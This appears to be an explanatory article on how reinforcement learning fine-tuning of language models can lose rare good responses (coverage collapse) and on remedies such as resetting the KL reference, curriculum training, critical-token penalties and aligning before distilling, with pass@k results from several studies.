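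Best-of-N always samples from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning samples from the model being trained, whose response coverage can get worse as it learns.

### How training can lose the best response

Huang and colleagues prove that this deterioration, which they call coverage collapse, can be extreme. They study REINFORCE, the simple policy gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. For any accuracy ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt and three kinds of response:

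- The best response has a reward of 1 and a base probability of 1/6.
- A close second has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3.
- About 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half.

The base model's response coverage is 6, so best-of-N needs only a handful of samples. REINFORCE, with any learning rate α up to 1/5, needs at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 α √ε)

steps before its average reward comes within ε of the best and stays there. Along the way, the probability of the best response falls below 7 × e^(−1/(4√ε)), although the average reward rises at every step of the decline. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part. It also holds with a KL penalty of any strength towards the base model.

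At ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. At ε = 0.01, however, the formula gives a lower bound of only about one step. The theorem shows how fast the problem can grow as the required accuracy increases, but not that it is severe at ε = 0.01.

The collapse happens because common responses learn faster than rare ones. The model keeps a score for each response and converts the scores into probabilities. One training step without a penalty changes a response's score by

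α × (its probability) × (its reward − the average reward).

At ε = 0.01 the average reward starts at 0.49. The first step raises the best response's score by 0.085α and the second-best's by 0.16α, almost twice as much, because it is twice as common. The second-best response then crowds out all the others, including the best one. Once the average reward is close to 0.97, the best response is only about 0.03 better than average and very rare, so its score hardly changes.

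### Why the KL penalty acts too late

A KL penalty towards the base model should counteract this, since it raises the reward for responses that have become rarer than they were under the base model. It effectively adds β × log(base probability / current probability) to a response's reward.

But the penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close enough to the best reward. To come within ε here, the KL solution must make the best response at least twice as likely as the second-best, which requires β to be at most about 2.2ε, or 0.022 when ε = 0.01. At that β, if the best response becomes 1,000 times rarer, the penalty adds only about 0.15 to its reward. The training step also multiplies this bonus by the response's current probability, now 1,000 times smaller, so the pull back towards the base model weakens as the response becomes rarer.

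### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to keep the penalty strong but move the reference:

1. Start with the base model as the reference.
2. Train with a strong KL penalty towards the reference, so that the policy improves a little and stays close.
3. Make the new policy the reference, and repeat from step 2.

If every round finds its exact KL solution, then after t rounds each response's probability is proportional to

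base probability × exp(t × reward/β).

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as a single round at β = 0.1. But the resets make each round an easier problem, and the optimal responses never become less likely. After t rounds, the average reward is at most β × log(response coverage)/t below the best. In the example where C is worth 0.95, with known rewards and β = 1, this bound guarantees an average reward within 0.05 of the best after 79 rounds, though 16 are enough.

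Training solves each round only approximately, and the errors add up. The main theorem allows for these errors only if they are very small. With a response coverage of 50, β = 1 and an allowed shortfall of 0.05, it requires 93 rounds, each ending within about 7 billionths of a nat of its exact solution. For at least 79% of prompts, the optimal responses then always stay at least half as likely as they were in the base model. Huang and colleagues advise solving each round properly, and they contrast this with common training recipes, which take only one to four gradient steps per batch.

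They also bound the total number of steps for models that adjust only the weights on a fixed set of features. On the problem above, this bound grows as 1/ε³. At ε = 0.0001 it is a trillion steps even before constant factors, more than the 57 billion in the lower bound for REINFORCE, so the proven advantage of resets appears only at smaller ε.

Resetting the reference sped up training in a simulation at a more ordinary accuracy. The best response started at a probability of 1/16, and the second-best had a reward of 0.8. Training took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 with a fixed reference, 2,911 with a reset every 100 steps, and 520 with a reset every 10 steps. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the collapse easy to see, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

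### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Coverage collapse concerns good responses that the base model already gives fairly often. Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model almost never finds. They mostly test this on math and code problems with checkable answers, and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

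Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%. Training raises the first to 95% and lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families and tasks. The trained models scored higher at small k, but their base models scored higher at large k. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the base model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

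A large k gives a model many chances to guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes. They checked 25 of the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one correct derivation for 24 of them. They also found that the trained model's responses were ones the base model was already likely to write, but this comparison used only two problems.

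Two attempts to preserve the base model's range failed. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This result suggests that a KL penalty does not necessarily protect rare solutions, although the penalty was too weak to test KL penalties in general.

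### Lost solutions can hide new ones

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can learn something new even as its pass@256 falls. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses checkable answers.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell.

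Their explanation is that most training goes to problems where pass@256 has no room to improve. Training typically samples eight responses per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is practically 100%. More training on that problem can only concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

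The argument is a little too strong for problems with a single lucky success. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%.

Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The model can learn from these problems because wrong answers get a reward of −1, so training pushes down the failures it has sampled and leaves more probability for everything else. Their full method gives each problem a weight according to how much it could still add to pass@k. These are the resulting pass@256 scores:

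| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 96.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 53.3 |
| Ordinary REINFORCE | 92.0 | 68.7 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| Weighted method | 96.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the weighted method avoids losses but adds almost nothing. The gain on AIME 2025 is larger, but it amounts to only three more problems solved out of 30. The method also raises pass@1 on every benchmark, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench.

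*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes most of its method's advantage to preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. It recommends that developers report which problems a model could solve before training but not after, since an overall score does not show these losses.

### Help from a teacher

Standard GRPO cannot learn anything from a problem when every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this with a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they:

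1. sample up to 256 solutions per problem to find out which problems the model solves rarely or never;
2. choose 10 rarely solved and 10 unsolved problems near the edge of its ability, and fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to them;
3. run GRPO on a suitable range of difficulties.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. The result shows that a small amount of outside help can produce a large gain, but it doesn't establish what reinforcement learning can do alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, extends the range of problems a model can solve.

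### What would count as new?

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define a new ability. A base model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of solving it. If that chance is 0.2%, the model will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. Training that raises the chance to 20% makes an existing solution more common, but in practice the model can now do something it almost never did before.

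*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how both descriptions can be true. The chance of solving a long problem is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. On a ten-step problem, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, its success rate rises to about 35%. The model has improved only skills it already had, but before training it almost never produced a complete solution.

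*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal model features whose measured link to reasoning was about zero early in reinforcement learning and clearly positive by the end. The paper concludes that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch. But a measured link near zero may also mean that a behaviour was too rare or too weak to detect.

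ProRL, a training recipe from 2025, periodically resets the reference policy in its KL penalty. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers reported that they did this because the penalty towards a fixed reference can come to dominate training and slow learning. Huang and colleagues also cite ProRL on when training can do more than amplify existing behaviour. ProRL combines the resets with a KL penalty and PPO-style limits on each update, so its success would not show how much the resets contribute.

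Yue, Chen, Cai and their colleagues experimented on models with at most 32 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence that ordinary training can lose rare solutions, but weak evidence about what new solutions much larger training runs can produce.

### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

Another way to make room for rare behaviour is to weaken the KL penalty only at certain points in a response. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, tested this on GPT-2, a small language model. They trained it to add numbers of up to seven digits step by step, then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. Most of the working stayed the same. The model had to act differently at only a few "critical tokens", mainly where it had to process the extra digit instead of treating the number as shorter. A mistake there always led to a wrong answer.

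The model was also less certain at these tokens than at others, so they multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the original model's certainty. Certainty is 1 when the model is sure of the next token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. This weakens the penalty at the critical tokens and mostly preserves it elsewhere.

The modified penalty gave clearly higher accuracy than the standard one. With the standard penalty, the probability of a correct choice at the critical tokens often rose and then fell back to where it had started, whereas with the modified penalty it stayed high after rising.

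This rule is almost the reverse of SPIBB's, since it gives the learner more freedom where the original model is unsure. It makes sense here because the uncertainty is about which token to choose, while the reward is exact and the learner can keep trying. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help when the original model is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays strong. They tested it only on this simple task.

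### Choosing a reference that has the behaviour

A developer can also start from a better reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) examines the common practice of distilling a large model into a small one and then training the small one on human preferences. Distillation tends to keep frequent behaviour and drop rare behaviour, so the small model that serves as the reference may almost never do what people want.

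In the earlier example, the KL solution at β = 0.1 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to only 2.2%. But if the large model writes the same response 1% of the time before distillation, the KL solution raises its probability to 99.6%.

Cha and Cho describe two obstacles. The small model hardly ever samples the missing behaviour, so it gets no reward for it, and even when it does sample it, the KL penalty discourages making it common. They also claim that DPO's training signal vanishes for such responses, but this does not follow when training starts from the reference model, as it usually does, because every pair of responses then starts with the same signal. If one response starts out a million times less likely than its rival, the signal at β = 0.1 is still about 40% of its initial strength when training has made the two equally likely.

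Their remedy is to reverse the usual order by training the large model on preferences before distilling it. In a simulation, the true distribution had eight clusters, the large model covered six of them, and the distilled model covered three or four. Training towards a rare cluster worked less well when it started from the distilled model than from the large one. With SmolLM2, a family of small language models, training on preferences before distilling gave higher rewards and more consistent results. Preserving the behaviour before training is probably easier than recovering it later, but it helps only if the large model already had the behaviour.

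### When the anchor should move

Resetting the baseline helps to find rare good behaviour, but it can also remove the baseline's protection. Nadjahi and colleagues pointed this out for learners with a fixed dataset. A penalty for departing from a fixed baseline is too conservative because it also restricts well-tested changes. If the baseline moves with each new policy, the learner ends up at the plug-in solution, just as it would with no penalty.

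The three-action example shows both effects. The table gives the policy's true value after a number of exact rounds at β = 1, with a reset after each. In the "old records" columns, the learner uses the original 100 records throughout. In the middle column, new trials give it the true average rewards from the second round on.

| Rounds | C worth 0.20, old records | C worth 0.20, new trials | C worth 0.95, old records |
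| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.537 | 0.565 |
| 5 | 0.510 | 0.562 | 0.629 |
| 10 | 0.372 | 0.604 | 0.809 |
| 20 | 0.211 | 0.661 | 0.943 |

With old records, the learner moves towards C in the same way whether C is good or bad, because the data are the same in both cases. Twenty rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.05, even though each round looks cautious on its own. With new trials, the first round's mistake is small enough to correct, and the learner moves towards B in later rounds.

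A fixed anchor is therefore safer when the evidence cannot improve, and a moving one is better when each round brings new and reliable rewards. Mathematics problems with checkable answers usually provide such rewards. A fixed reward model does not, because its scores for each round's new responses still come from the same old comparisons. If it overrates some kind of response, each reset of the anchor lets the policy move further towards that kind. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath, an earlier recipe from DeepSeek, resets the anchor when it retrains the reward model, so the anchor moves only when the reward model is updated too.
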